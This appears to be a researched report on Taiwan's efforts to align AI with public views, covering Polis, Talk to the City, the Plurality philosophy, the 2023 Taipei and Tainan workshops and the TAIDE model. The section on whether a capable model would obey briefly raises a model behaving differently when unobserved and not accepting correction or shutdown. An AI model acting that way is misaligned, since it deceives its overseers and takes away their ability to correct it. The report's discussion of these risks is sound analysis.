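In Polis conversations, 81.7 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agrees than disagrees. Some of this is no doubt real common ground, but the software is also more likely to show people popular statements. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the weight in the lottery of an otherwise equal statement that everyone rejects. After thirty votes, the ratio is 961. A proposal that nearly everyone would reject can therefore rarely be shown after its first votes, although broad rejection is also useful for a government to know about.

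An accident may show how much this matters. From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug gave all statements the same weight, and Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with earlier ones. The comparison has yet to appear. (Taiwan has had its own copy of the software, polis.tw, since 2023, so the bug may not have reached it.)

Vague wording also makes agreement easier. Almost anyone can support "AI should be safe", because it commits them to nothing. In Devine and colleagues' OpenAI-funded pilot, 307 of 389 statements about general priorities reached 70 per cent agreement. When young participants considered whether AI should adapt its answers on human rights to local law and culture, only 2 of 51 statements did. Vagueness doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because 43 of 75 statements reached the threshold when participants in Taiwan considered the same narrower question.

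Consensus can also be concrete enough for regulators to write into a rule, as it was on liability insurance in the Uber vote. But the score alone doesn't distinguish a concrete statement from a platitude. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) points out that everyone may approve of an opinion because they take it for granted, and proposes giving more weight to the issues at the core of a debate. In 2021, Small and colleagues planned a simpler feature that would let participants mark a statement as important to them.

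Polis also doesn't require participants to make trade-offs. They can vote for both more inspectors and lower fees, and nothing on the screen shows that the fees have to pay for the inspectors. Small and colleagues accept that Polis is poor at setting priorities. They point to All Our Ideas, a tool that shows people two options at a time and makes them pick one. Setting a budget would need an even stricter tool, with prices and a spending limit.

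The makers' main answer is that Polis results should go into a later stage, where people can argue about trade-offs. vTaiwan's deliberation on AI regulation had an online Polis vote and then a workshop, where organisers measured opinions before and after the discussion. One measure, the "Consensus Index", is the share of answers that match the majority's. Statement 1 would score higher than Statement 2 on this index, so two stages of one exercise can define consensus in opposite ways.

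In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, cited by Gelauff, a nationally representative sample saw different summaries of a conversation. Participants felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by the one from Polis. This is evidence against how Polis chooses which statements to highlight, but not against how it collects votes.

### Talk to the City

The AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, developed Talk to the City to make sense of what people say in interviews, discussion transcripts and survey answers. It can also take in Polis data. Turan and McKenzie, who were on the team that built it, set out its four steps in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (2024).

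1. A language model reads all the material and draws up a list of topics and subtopics.
2. It extracts the main claims from each contribution and files them under those topics, with the original words attached.
3. It merges claims that have the same content.
4. The software sorts the topics by the number of claims and produces an interactive report.

Devine and colleagues distinguish Polis, which groups people, from Talk to the City, which groups ideas. In Talk to the City, two opponents can appear under the same topic, and one person can appear under many. Grouping by ideas preserves the reasons that Polis leaves out. But the report ranks topics by how many claims people made about them, so a topic at the top doesn't necessarily have wide agreement.

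Talk to the City had a large test in Taiwan in 2023, when the Taiwan AI Academy held five workshops, known as the AI Assembly, on subjects including medical data and education. More than 400 people took part, and the organisers collected over 2,000 opinions. The tool identified themes that ran across the workshops without being on any agenda, such as AI's effects on society and culture. But its report was long and hard to skim, with some topics divided into the maximum of ten subtopics.

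In one version of the report, the model combined two participants' questions into a claim that neither had made. One had asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce the number of times patients came to hospital, and the other had asked whether technology would reduce the number of people accompanying them. The model wrote that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. A hospital planner would need to keep the two questions apart.

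Other errors are harder to spot because they leave something out. In a Michigan project, the tool processed interviews with 12 people, most of whom had been in prison. One woman had been unable to find housing after her release, so she moved into an abandoned house and repaired it over several years, until the owner signed it over to her. Every version of the report left her story out of the quotations on housing. Turan and McKenzie also warn that developers' efforts to make models less offensive may lead the models to soften participants' real opinions. A summary could then make the public look more polite, and perhaps more united, than it is.

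The Michigan interviewees checked all 529 claims in the report and flagged 4.91 per cent as wrong, misfiled or unwanted. For one person the figure was 13.5 per cent. The check did not measure omissions, so it would have missed the story of the house. The interviews were in English and the model was GPT-4, from 2023, so the rate could be quite different for newer models or for discussions in Traditional Chinese. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* estimates that up to 10 per cent of the opinions extracted in its early reports were redundant or in the wrong place.

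Polis's makers ran into a related problem when they tried using language models to write summaries. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that the limit on how much text a model could take in at once significantly affected the quality of the results.

The person running Talk to the City has considerable influence, comparable to a Polis moderator's. They can edit the model's instructions, suggest themes for the main topics and decide how readily it merges similar claims. Publishing the instructions would let others see how they had used that influence. Turan and McKenzie recommend linking each summary to the original words and asking participants to confirm it. Links let readers catch a false merger like the one about hospital visits, but someone still has to read the transcripts to find what the model left out.

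## What does plurality say about aligning AI?

Polis and Talk to the City can show what people want from an AI system, but they don't settle whose wishes should govern it. Tang's answer comes from plurality, a political philosophy. Tang and the political economist Glen Weyl present it as a path between techno-libertarianism and centralised control of AI in *Plurality*, a 2024 book that dozens of volunteers helped to write. Weyl had already credited much of the idea to Tang and the philosopher Danielle Allen in *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022).

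The book covers voting, markets, media and many other topics. Tang and Caroline Green, of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, later worked out what it implies for AI models.

### Technology for cooperation across difference

In Plurality's *What is ⿻?*, Weyl, Tang and their co-authors define plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". (The symbol, made of interlocking squares, stands for the idea throughout the book.) They break the definition into three parts and link each to a thinker:

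- **Description (Hannah Arendt).** Society is neither a heap of isolated individuals nor one uniform whole. People belong to many overlapping groups, which shape who they are.
- **Value (Danielle Allen).** Diversity fuels progress. Like any fuel it can explode, and societies succeed largely by putting it to use.
- **Programme (Audrey Tang).** Engineers should build digital technology that turns differences into cooperation and keeps them from ending in conflict.

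Tang's ministerial title contained the same idea, since 數位 means "digital" but also, applied to people, "plural".

Plurality argues against two ideologies, which its chapter *A Widening Gulf* calls technocracy and libertarianism. Technocrats expect AI to make goods cheap and abundant. They want the gains shared, usually through a universal basic income, because a small group might control the systems. They also want strong, often central, control to keep AI from escaping human direction. The chapter's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI and China's national AI plan. Libertarians expect cryptography and markets to replace politics and free individuals from governments. The chapter presents the investor Peter Thiel as their intellectual leader.

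Weyl and Tang think technocrats and libertarians make the same mistake. Both recognise only individuals and society as a whole, disagreeing about how much authority each should have, and overlook the congregations, professions and neighbourhoods in between. A technocrat aligning AI would look for one set of values for everybody, while a libertarian would let each customer choose. A pluralist has reason to object to both, since neighbours whose chatbots agree with them have less common ground to argue from.

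These descriptions were written by an opponent, and the technocratic camp is suspiciously large, including OpenAI, DeepMind, the Chinese government and, in a milder form, several American commentators. RadicalxChange's *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century*, an earlier essay that borrowed the same three-way division from the computer game Civilization VI, concedes that most people are somewhere in the middle.

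### Why cooperate at all?

The main reason given in Plurality's chapter *Collaborative Technology and Democracy* is that people who differ can achieve more together than separately. If v(A) is what group A achieves alone, cooperation is beneficial when v(A and B together) > v(A) + v(B). The chapter's term for this is supermodularity. Strictly, supermodularity is a stronger condition, under which a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group within it.

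David Ricardo's 1817 theory of trade is the standard example. Two countries can both gain if each specialises in the goods it makes relatively efficiently, even when one country is better at making everything. They gain because their relative efficiencies differ. In plurality, the gain need not be money, because the people cooperating decide by their own norms what counts as a gain.

Weyl and Tang also cite work by the economist Oded Galor, who links economic growth to how well societies use their diversity. But Galor estimates diversity from how far a population's ancestors migrated from Africa, which has little to do with disputes about software.

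Cooperation also reduces the differences it depends on, as when trade brings new dishes to every city and makes the cities more alike. Plurality therefore calls for tools that allow more consensus while leaving room for more diversity, rather than tools that simply maximize agreement. In approval voting, for example, people vote for as many candidates as they like, so the winner needs broad support, yet nobody has to abandon a minor candidate for fear of spoiling the result.

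### The case for community-set norms

Put together with Tang's later work, the book's argument about alignment comes to this:

1. Communities differ in their norms, and some of these differences would remain even if everyone had the same facts.
2. No single developer can know all these norms, or has the standing to rank them.
3. Norms change as communities meet and learn from each other, so a list fixed in advance will go wrong.
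4. The people who live by a norm, and with the system that applies it, are best placed to decide what it should be.
5. Therefore communities should set the norms of the AI systems they use, and should be able to revise them.

Suppose two towns use the same chatbot to advise bereaved families. In one town the sons decide how to bury a parent, and in the other all the children decide together. Telling each town about the other's custom won't remove the difference, and a developer who picks one answer for both will be wrong in at least one of them.

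*Plurality* argues against judging progress, as economists often want to, by a single "social welfare function", a formula that scores how well everyone is doing. Such a formula, it says, requires a "view from nowhere", which nobody has. The formula also becomes less reliable the more ambitiously people use it, because those who connect deeply with others unlike themselves discover what was wrong with their first idea of the good. *A Widening Gulf* adds that the engineers now making such choices come mostly from similar backgrounds.

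It is easier to show that a developer lacks the authority to rank norms than that it cannot know them. A company can learn about norms by running surveys, and in Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation*, Weyl and Tang themselves imagine training a model on a community's writings until it can represent that community in discussion. If this worked, a developer could learn a great deal about both towns' burial customs but would still have no authority to choose between them.

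According to the same chapter, a properly plural model should offer a range of reasonable answers, adapt to different perspectives and accurately match the outlook of specific populations. One company could attempt all of this with one model, so diverse norms do not necessarily require local models. The conclusion that communities should have control also depends on the claim that the people affected are best placed to decide, which is more about democracy than about AI.

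### Many local models

Tang envisions many small AI systems. Civic AI, the website of Tang and Green's project, calls each one a "Kami", after the spirits of particular places in Japanese tradition, and describes it as "a bounded local steward, not a universal governor". According to The Living Library's *Civic AI*, a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off its Kami. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang ties each Kami to one "garden" and contrasts it with a "paper-clipping" force. The term comes from a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything into them.

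Tang describes a procedure in which a community runs its own alignment assembly, tunes a local model on the results and checks whether the new model serves its needs better. Tang says "none of this is theoretical", though a town would still need computers and somebody who knows how to tune a model. Taiwan's TAIDE model serves a whole country, which is much larger than the communities this procedure seems meant for.

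Tang has also used the phrase "reverse alignment" for a proposal to change institutions and society so that they become distributed like the internet. Most people who talk about alignment want to fit AI to what people value, which Tang rejects as "taming AI".

In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang gave Community Notes as an example already in use. This feature of the social network X lets users add corrections to misleading posts. *Augmented Deliberation* explains the method. The software uses users' ratings to work out a spectrum of opinion, which usually resembles left and right, and places each rater on it. It then separates a note's support into how well the note fits the raters' positions and a quality that doesn't depend on position. X publishes the note if its quality score is high enough, so enthusiasm from only one side isn't sufficient. Like Polis's group-informed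 consensus, this rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

### The 6-Pack of Care

In the Oxford podcast *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green (2025) introduced a framework for building such systems. They turned each of the political theorist Joan Tronto's five phases of care into a design principle, or "pack", and added a sixth. They launched the wider project, Civic AI, at Oxford in March 2026. RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026) calls the project an "engineering blueprint".

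1. **Attentiveness ("caring about").** Listen before acting. Software that finds agreement across groups turns local stories into a shared understanding of what people need.
2. **Responsibility ("taking care of").** Someone commits to meeting the need. An "engagement contract" sets real deadlines and holds money in escrow, so that breaking a promise has consequences.
3. **Competence ("care-giving").** Do the work well and let others check it. Operators make the process transparent, gather feedback quickly and install automatic "circuit breakers".
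4. **Responsiveness ("care-receiving").** The people who receive the care help to correct it. The system changes with their input and puts healthy relationships above its own survival.
5. **Solidarity ("caring with").** Many systems and organisations cooperate under shared norms that keep them accountable to each other.
6. **Symbiosis ("kami of care").** The AI exists for its community, stops at "enough" and stays local. Its community can retire it.

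Attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness form a loop in which people's reactions to the care they receive show what needs attention next. Solidarity extends the loop across organisations, and symbiosis limits the reach of each system.

The material on responsibility is the most concrete. Tronto calls the excuses people use to escape their duties of care "passes". For example, a devoted parent may claim to be exempt from caring about anyone else's children, and a donor may claim that charity makes collective duties unnecessary. The contracts should expose such passes and let people revoke them. Civic AI adds a pass specific to AI, the excuse that a community's language, traditions and know-how are free material. If a Kami relies on them, its contract has to recognise the people who maintain them as contributors.

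Tang and Green do not expect AI to feel anything. According to Civic AI, they want to translate the relationships involved in care into something "machine-checkable". Designers who try this risk maximising whatever is simple to describe and easy to achieve, a danger described in Weyl and Tang's book. For example, a Kami could answer every complaint by the deadline and still serve people badly.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* calls the six principles "sufficient" and compares them to muscle groups. The comparison makes the principles easier to remember but does little to show that the list is complete.

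### Would a capable model obey?

The thinkers Weyl and Tang call technocrats, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worry about AI escaping human control. In their view, asking a town about its burial customs doesn't solve the hard problem, which is that a capable model might learn what the town wants to hear and act differently once nobody is checking.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes alignment as "not only a technical problem", which implies that it is partly one. Tang and Green respond to the technical part by giving each system one job, little power and an off switch, so that it can do less harm when it fails. These precautions are sensible, but they are a reason to build small systems regardless of who sets the norms. A developer who has never consulted anybody could take them too.

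The principle of responsiveness also depends on having a model that accepts correction, and even its own shutdown. Technical researchers are still trying to build such a model, and writing the requirement into a framework doesn't produce one.

Competition makes matters worse, because a Kami that spends computing power on looking after people may fall behind a rival that does the bare minimum. Shared norms could prevent this if someone enforced them, but an enforcer strong enough to restrain capable AI systems would resemble the central authority that Tang wants to avoid.

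Weyl and Tang have a better reply in *A Widening Gulf*, which links the danger from misaligned AI to societies' declining ability to make sense of events and act together. If they are right, deliberation can help a country agree on controls and pay for them. But whether the controls work is a technical question, and the objection still applies to it.

### When local norms conflict with human rights

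In one of the two imaginary towns, daughters have no say in a parent's burial. A chatbot that follows the town's norms will tell daughters they have no say. Participants in the OpenAI-funded pilot of 2023 disagreed about this kind of case. Some wanted universal norms for AI, and others wanted local ones.

Weyl and Tang set some limits on what communities can decide. In Plurality, they describe human rights as the "operating system" on which cooperation and democracy run. This can be consistent with their attack on the "view from nowhere", because one can let communities choose their own goals while still ruling out some of the ways they might treat people.

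But this does change the argument's conclusion, because communities may then set norms only within limits that they do not set alone. Somebody has to decide whether excluding the daughters breaches a right, and then enforce that decision against a town that disagrees. A court could do this for a model that a ministry runs. There may be no practical way to do it for a model on a privately owned computer, in which case local control would protect the sons' privilege.

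### Who draws the boundaries?

Suppose the daughters have moved to a city. It matters a great deal whether they still belong to the community that decides. The argument against a single developer also applies inside the town, because people there disagree too, and the council may be no better placed than a company to rank their norms.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism of assemblies chosen by lot. It argues that they miss how real publics work because they rest on a model of disinterested individuals exchanging reasons and treat groups as temporary collections of those individuals. Weyl and Tang could agree with much of this, since they put groups at the centre of social life, but they would then need to explain which groups get to decide.

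Part of their answer is that people can belong to several communities, so nobody has to belong to one for all purposes. *Augmented Deliberation* suggests discovering opinion groups from data instead of relying on inherited categories, and choosing a committee so that the people it represents worst are marginalised as little as possible. Tang adds "social portability", the ability to move between providers.

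These measures help, but each has limits. Gelauff found that the number of groups in a Polis conversation can change with the method of calculation, so whoever chooses the method can still influence the result. Portability is little use to a patient whose only nearby hospital has one chatbot. Civic AI admits that bounded systems can become insular and that local problem-solving can become fragmentation, but calls these "engineering tensions, not refutations". That dismisses the problem too quickly, because deciding who belongs is a political decision that engineers have no special claim to make.

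### Who owns the strongest models?

A town could settle its norms and membership and still depend on a distant company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the concentration of deliberative infrastructure in private hands among the risks of using AI in democracy. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader point in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), his essay on Weyl and Tang's book. Following the political scientist Henry Farrell, he writes that modern information technology gives its creators continuing power over its users. If a town rents its chatbot, the supplier can change the model overnight. X's ownership of Community Notes similarly weakens it as an example of citizens in charge.

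Tang shares the worry. In a conversation with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, Tang argued that the people closest to the harm need a way to report it, seek redress and realign the models, and that they must not lag far behind the leading laboratories. In *Reframing Impact* (2026), an interview with the AI Now Institute, Tang warned that a country can spread computing power widely and still give up "the sovereignty of alignment" if it doesn't align its models locally.

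Tang's remedies are local models, easier switching between providers, and work with the companies, including the assemblies that OpenAI and Anthropic ran with CIP. A local model is an alternative wherever a modest system is good enough, as it may well be for advising bereaved families. For work that needs the strongest model, a community can ask the company to adopt its norms but cannot force it to. A right to switch providers would give the community some leverage, though it could switch only to the few that offer comparable models.

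Microsoft also funds research on plurality. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, which cites Weyl and Tang's book as the statement of its approach, argues that only a small fraction of the money going into AI reaches the civic institutions that society needs to absorb the technology. Microsoft could direct more of its own AI spending to those institutions without an assembly.

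## What did people in Taipei and Tainan ask of AI in 2023?

The digital ministry first asked the public what it wanted from AI through the Ideathon, a contest for ideas about life in 2040. The ministry founded the contest in 2022, and the Taiwan Design Research Institute ran the second edition, according to PR Newswire's *2023 Ideathon Announces Global Open Call in July* (2023). The theme was diversity and inclusion. The contest drew 2,013 entries, mostly from people aged 25 to 44, and students made up about 24 per cent, according to the ministry's slides.

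The Ministry of Digital Affairs revised the Ideathon's entry rules to deal with work made with generative AI. Before the workshops, according to the ministry, Tang also presented the contest as a way for the public to take part in a "Taiwan Model" of AI, made up of open models and "democratic alignment".

### The online vote

By 1 August 2023, the 403 people in the Polis vote had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, or about 21 each. *Democratizing AI* (Huang 2023), a speech by a member of the project team, describes them as Ideathon attendees, while the ministry's report calls them "netizens" with an interest in AI.

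Of the 145 people who voted on whether AI-generated content should be labelled with its sources, 95 per cent agreed that it should. About 92 per cent wanted civil servants to be trained before using AI at work, and about the same share wanted humans to keep the final judgement. Eighty-eight per cent wanted rules on AI to take account of different cultures, not just one country's views. These are usable demands, but several other popular statements didn't commit anyone to do anything. For example, 94 per cent agreed with a recommendation to use AI with a positive attitude. Only one statement received unanimous agreement, and just 27 people voted on it.

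Polis sorted 260 of the voters into three groups and left out the other 143. One group valued contact between people, another was fairly neutral and the third was optimistic about AI. The university team found no significant conflict between the groups. The team interpreted the majority view as positive about generative AI, with a need for controls in some areas.

People disagreed more about whether they could trust the government to use AI in its work. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' Chinese draft of the results, 36 per cent of 48 voters agreed and 35 per cent disagreed. The published English page has only 5 per cent disagreeing, which doesn't fit its listing as a divisive statement. The English page also garbles a statement that human creations are more meaningful than AI's, so that 60 per cent of voters seem to prefer the AI's work. Each version gives two different results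 for a statement against relying on AI alone in security and judgement (92 per cent of 157 voters and 89 per cent of 77), so the figures are best read as approximate.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs also hosts a Talk to the City report, which divides the statements from the vote into 151 arguments on four topics. The largest topic, with 40 per cent of the arguments, was how people would adapt to AI. Law and ethics had 21 per cent. These are percentages of arguments, not people, and the software split at least one statement into two. According to the report's summary, "the participants" also called for internet users to register under their real names. The summary gives no figure for how many agreed, and the proposal is not among the widely supported statements in the ministry's tables.

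### A day at six tables

National Chengchi University's *International College of Innovation Participates in 'Democratizing AI Futures' Social Dialogue* (2023) describes how three of the university's units helped run the workshops in Taipei on 26 August and Tainan on 2 September. The Centre for Innovative Democracy helped design the discussion. The Centre for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability led the discussion and wrote up the notes. The International College of Innovation helped build an exhibit that turned visitors' selfies into scenes from the future, and later used AI to analyse the notes.

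Tang has said that the organisers invited people who had raised "very good points" online. The ministry's report describes a less selective mix of Ideathon volunteers and invited experts. Each city was to have six tables, each with six people from relevant communities, two experts and two facilitators. Excluding facilitators, that made 96 places over the two days, and 95 people took part. About four in ten were under 30, 61 per cent were men, and roughly one in six worked for the government.

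Each day began with a short play. In the first scene, an office worker finds a picture competition that has a good prize and closes in less than ten hours. He makes his entry with generative AI in under six hours. A reviewer notices this, finds that parts of the picture come from other people's work, and asks the organisers to disqualify him. In the second scene, a schoolboy writes software that makes his teacher look like a famous actress. A classmate uses it to make a picture of the boy crying, and his parent sees it and complains to the school. The dean is using AI to write official documents when he or she hears the complaint.

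The play made the subject easy to approach, and its first scene presented roughly the same problem as the Ideathon. It probably also encouraged people to think first about cheating and fake images.

The tables then took one topic each. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists the questions, which included these:

- **Government's own use of AI:** if senior civil servants train an AI that then trains new recruits, what happens to the civil service in the long run?
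- **Supervision:** most AI experts work in industry, so how strictly can the government supervise it?
- **Identifying information:** would it help the public if AI products had to carry information about their sources?
- **Open data:** what follows if AI writes research papers and nobody can see how it reached its results?
- **Intellectual property:** can an AI own copyright, and is it unethical to train one on other people's published work?
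- **Education and thinking:** what happens to students who come to depend on instant answers?

In the morning, participants discussed the benefits and risks for individuals, for the groups most affected and for the country. In the afternoon, they turned their answers into proposals for laws, government plans or contests. The organisers seated experts at tables that matched their fields but assigned the volunteers at random. The team later admitted that some participants knew their topic well while others relied on imagination, and it recommended choosing a single topic or occupation next time.

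### What the two cities wanted

The ministry's report opens with three concerns about AI's effects on society, all from Taipei. (The English page runs the two cities' results together without saying which is which, but the draft has the headings.)

The first question was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI frees. Someone who can finish a day's work by noon may get the afternoon off, be given twice as many tasks or lose their job. Participants did not settle the question. The proposals for individuals dealt with training and more chances to take part in public decisions, neither of which determines how an employer shares the gains.

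The second concern was how to tell whether information from AI is true, especially in companies that use AI to work faster and may act on false information. The third was that relying on AI could limit how people think and create. Participants wanted society to protect human warmth and well-being as AI became routine.

Tainan's list was more about the economy. People at most tables there also thought that judging the accuracy of information would be an essential skill for the next generation. But they saw upgrading industry, from individual workers to whole sectors, as the key to competing in future. They also wanted the state to turn its AI policy into a system that different fields could use.

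The proposals differed too:

| | Taipei | Tainan |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing AI content | Government guidance on how to trace sources | A compulsory identification code or "seed" on finished work |
| Oversight | Regular public hearings, and review committees inside companies | Companies supply databases for the government to file; the government or a community network checks content |
| Contest entries | No separate category for AI, but entrants must disclose how they used it | Categories based on how much of the work is AI's |
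| Advice and training | AI as a coach or judge, with people keeping a share of the decision | Courses in AI literacy, and advice for those developing AI products |

A seed is the starting number an image generator uses. The same seed, model and instructions should reproduce the same picture, so a judge could check how an entrant had made it. One Tainan table suggested a contest category for "chanting", slang for writing prompts. The English page translates the category as "singing groups".

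The university's AI analysis found that participants in Taipei talked mostly about ethics, and those in Tainan about practical uses and whether the law could keep up. The ministry's lists partly support this. Tainan participants were keener on industry and compulsory marking, while those in Taipei leaned towards guidance and self-regulation. But both groups wanted traceable sources and better education, and many of their differences were about how to achieve shared goals.

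These results can't support Tang's stronger claim that the cities had "very different expectations" of AI's role in the community. Each city had about 48 participants, so a few more lawyers in one room or engineers in the other could have produced the same contrast. The ministry compared the two groups by gender, but gave their ages and occupations only for both cities together.

### Were there two constitutions?

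In *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang described the workshops as a way "to formulate our collective constitution" for TAIDE, a document that would tell the model how to behave. In 2024, Tang said that the online and in-person stages had "co-created" constitutional documents. Tang also said in another account that the assemblies had "produced different constitutions (model specs) city by city", but elsewhere mentioned only "some constitutional guidelines".

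The ministry's list of outputs includes no document setting out principles for either city, so there are no published principles to quote or compare. The list links to the Polis results and to Talk to the City, and the report contains recommendations to government and industry.

Turan and Tang, in *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, give a better idea of what may have existed. Tang told Turan that the ministry was using transcripts of the workshop videos to "constitutionally align TAIDE", and that preparing them took a lot of careful reading and summarising by people. On this account the raw material was two days of talk, and somebody still had to turn it into principles. An unpublished list may exist for each city. If so, its writers made important choices that participants and outsiders cannot check. (Whether any of this reached TAIDE is a separate question.)

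They would also have had to add a lot. None of the six tables' published questions was about how a chatbot should answer people, although Tang has described the workshops as settling what is normal "for AI to respond". A few of the popular Polis statements could easily be turned into instructions to a model. "AI-generated content should label its sources" could become an instruction to cite sources, and the statement on cultures could become one to consider more than one country's views. But most of what people asked for in 2023 was addressed to ministries, schools and companies and could not be converted this way, such as "Civil servants should receive training".

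### What the ministry could learn from 95 people

An exercise like this is good for finding questions. The university team observed that most discussion of AI in Taiwan was about industrial development, such as how companies could cut costs. Participants in Taipei asked who would receive the savings, a question a ministry can take seriously regardless of how many people raise it.

The results cannot show how common a view is. In the report, "most groups" in a city means at least four of six tables, and the people at them were volunteers drawn largely from a contest about the future. Probably few participants in either city distrusted AI or had never used it.

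Tang nevertheless credited the Ideathon with showing that Taiwanese people want government to go first in using generative AI. The published results don't support this claim, even for the participants. Online voters wanted civil servants trained and confidential information protected, which suggests they would accept careful use, but they split almost evenly on whether government use of AI was trustworthy. In Tainan, participants suggested that private industry start an AI platform and help the public sector build it.

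The Ministry of Digital Affairs said that it would adjust the language model and work with a think tank of the NSTC on rules and training for government use of AI. The cabinet had already published guidelines on that subject, so the workshops could at most have influenced later rules. Huang said that the team would publish the deliberation data, with participants' permission, for policymakers and developers anywhere to use. The university team suggested keeping in touch with the participants who had practical experience and holding further workshops for particular occupations.

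The ministry could settle only the contest rules by itself, and the advice on them conflicted. Online, 66 per cent of those who voted on the idea wanted a separate award for AI works and 15 per cent did not. At most tables in Taipei, participants saw no need to separate the entries. Participants in Tainan wanted separate categories, but pointed out that these would be meaningless unless judges could recognise AI work. The ministry did not say in its report which advice it would follow.

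## Was Taiwan's language model TAIDE trained on citizens' views?

The largest claim made for the Taipei and Tainan workshops is Tang's statement that "we actually tuned" the language model TAIDE with the hopes and fears people voiced there. The model's published training record does not confirm this, but the record has a gap, so citizens' views could have been used in training without appearing in it.

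### Why the NSTC wanted its own model

The NSTC launched TAIDE in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted a foundation for generative AI in Traditional Chinese, Taiwan's script, according to Focus Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* (2024). Most Chinese text online comes from China and is in simplified characters. In Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026), Chang Chau-lyan, who heads the national supercomputing centre, says that 90 per cent of the Chinese-language text used to train the leading foreign models comes from China. The article gives no source for the figure, but it is plausible because China has about 60 times Taiwan's population. Chang argues that models trained on this mix answer questions about Taiwan from a Chinese point of view.

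TAIDE concentrates on five office tasks: translating Chinese to English, translating English to Chinese, writing emails, writing articles, and summarising. Chang says many people wrongly believe that it is supposed to replace ChatGPT.

Lee Yuh-jye, one of the project's conveners, gave Commonwealth Magazine a more political reason, in remarks that Global Voices translated. He argued that Taiwan could not ban TikTok and would not be able to ban ERNIE Bot, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot. If Taiwan had its own engine, he said, "at least people have a choice".

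### The chatbot that named Xi Jinping as leader

In early October 2023, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a model called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. When users asked who led the country, its answer was Xi Jinping. It gave the national anthem as China's "March of the Volunteers" and National Day as 1 October, which is China's; Taiwan's is 10 October. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) reports that the model also gave its nationality as Chinese and its makers as two laboratories in Shanghai. The academy took the model down on 9 October.

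Politicians on both sides treated the answers as a security problem. Fan Yun, a legislator from the ruling party, called them "an issue of cognitive warfare", and Sean Liao of the opposition Kuomintang thought the risk was worse than TikTok's. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the academy described the model as the work of individual researchers, and that the researcher in charge said its design did not account for questions about the anthem and National Day. According to *Can AI Achieve Common Good and Well-being?* (Lian), the model was for research on the Ming and Qing dynasties and had a budget of NT$300,000 (under US$10,000). The academy's president, James Liao, said that the researcher had been in a hurry and had hoped the public would help test it.

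Lee and Liao explained the failure differently. *China data slowing Taiwan's AI efforts* (Ou and Chin, 2023) reported that Lee blamed web content from China that had reached the chatbot through Llama 2, the Meta model it was built on. Liao said that the researcher had converted training data from simplified to traditional characters. Conversion changes only the script, so a sentence that puts National Day on 1 October still does so afterwards.

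The answer about Shanghai fits Liao's explanation better. Sentences in which a chatbot introduces itself and names its makers are common in the example conversations that developers use for tuning, and much rarer on ordinary web pages. The researcher had used such a collection, the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist. (Radio Free Asia also mentions a second underlying model, Atom-7b, which may have contributed.)

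Academia Sinica said that the model had nothing to do with TAIDE. The subheading of Ou and Chin's article blamed data sets "that the NSTC has been using", but the only faulty chatbot in the article is the academy's. Lee still concluded that Taiwan needed a domestic model, and the affair gave anyone building one a concrete idea of what "Taiwanese values" meant. The date of National Day is a factual matter that doesn't require an assembly, but whether a Taiwanese chatbot should ever describe itself as Chinese is a harder question, because most people in Taiwan don't identify that way but some do.

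### How the team makes TAIDE

The TAIDE team adapts models that other developers have already trained. Lee said in 2024 that Meta had used 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3, while "we only have 72". Starting from a finished model saves most of the computing, but TAIDE inherits whatever facts and attitudes the original developer's data contained.

In an early step, the team added 24,720 Chinese characters and frequent words to the model's vocabulary, according to *TAIDE*, an account of the project by Li, a team member. A language model reads text in units called tokens, and it needs several tokens to represent a character missing from its vocabulary. This slows the model down and uses up more of the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The model card (a developer's description of a model and its training) for the Llama 3 version does not list the added vocabulary among its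 features, so the addition may belong mainly to the earlier Llama 2 version.

The model then went through continued pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token in a large body of new text. Hugging Face's *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF* reproduces the model card, which lists about 140 gigabytes of this text. It includes 30 years of reports from Taiwan's Central News Agency, civil court rulings from 2013 to 2023, the legislature's gazette, education ministry dictionaries, Traditional Chinese Wikipedia and 20 books of children's stories. The team removed duplicates, phone numbers, email addresses, and material on gambling and pornography. The model went through the text once, and the text included 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese.

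Li writes that the team used only licensed data, and TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* describes negotiations with government bodies and private publishers. Li's claim is credible for the Taiwanese material, but the English data includes RedPajama-Data-V2, a public collection of crawled web pages, and the team cannot have negotiated with everyone who wrote those pages.

Editors, judges and officials wrote most of the Taiwanese text. The list includes no forum or social network. Lee had complained that much of what people post on Taiwan's forums is gibberish, short-lived slang and quarrels. Excluding forum posts probably made the model more reliable. It also means that, apart from Wikipedia, TAIDE learned little of its Chinese from members of the public writing for themselves.

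The last step on the card is instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. The team trained Llama 2 models to generate 128,000 pairs of prompts and responses, then trained TAIDE on the whole set three times. The topics included translation, programming, creative writing and "Taiwanese values".

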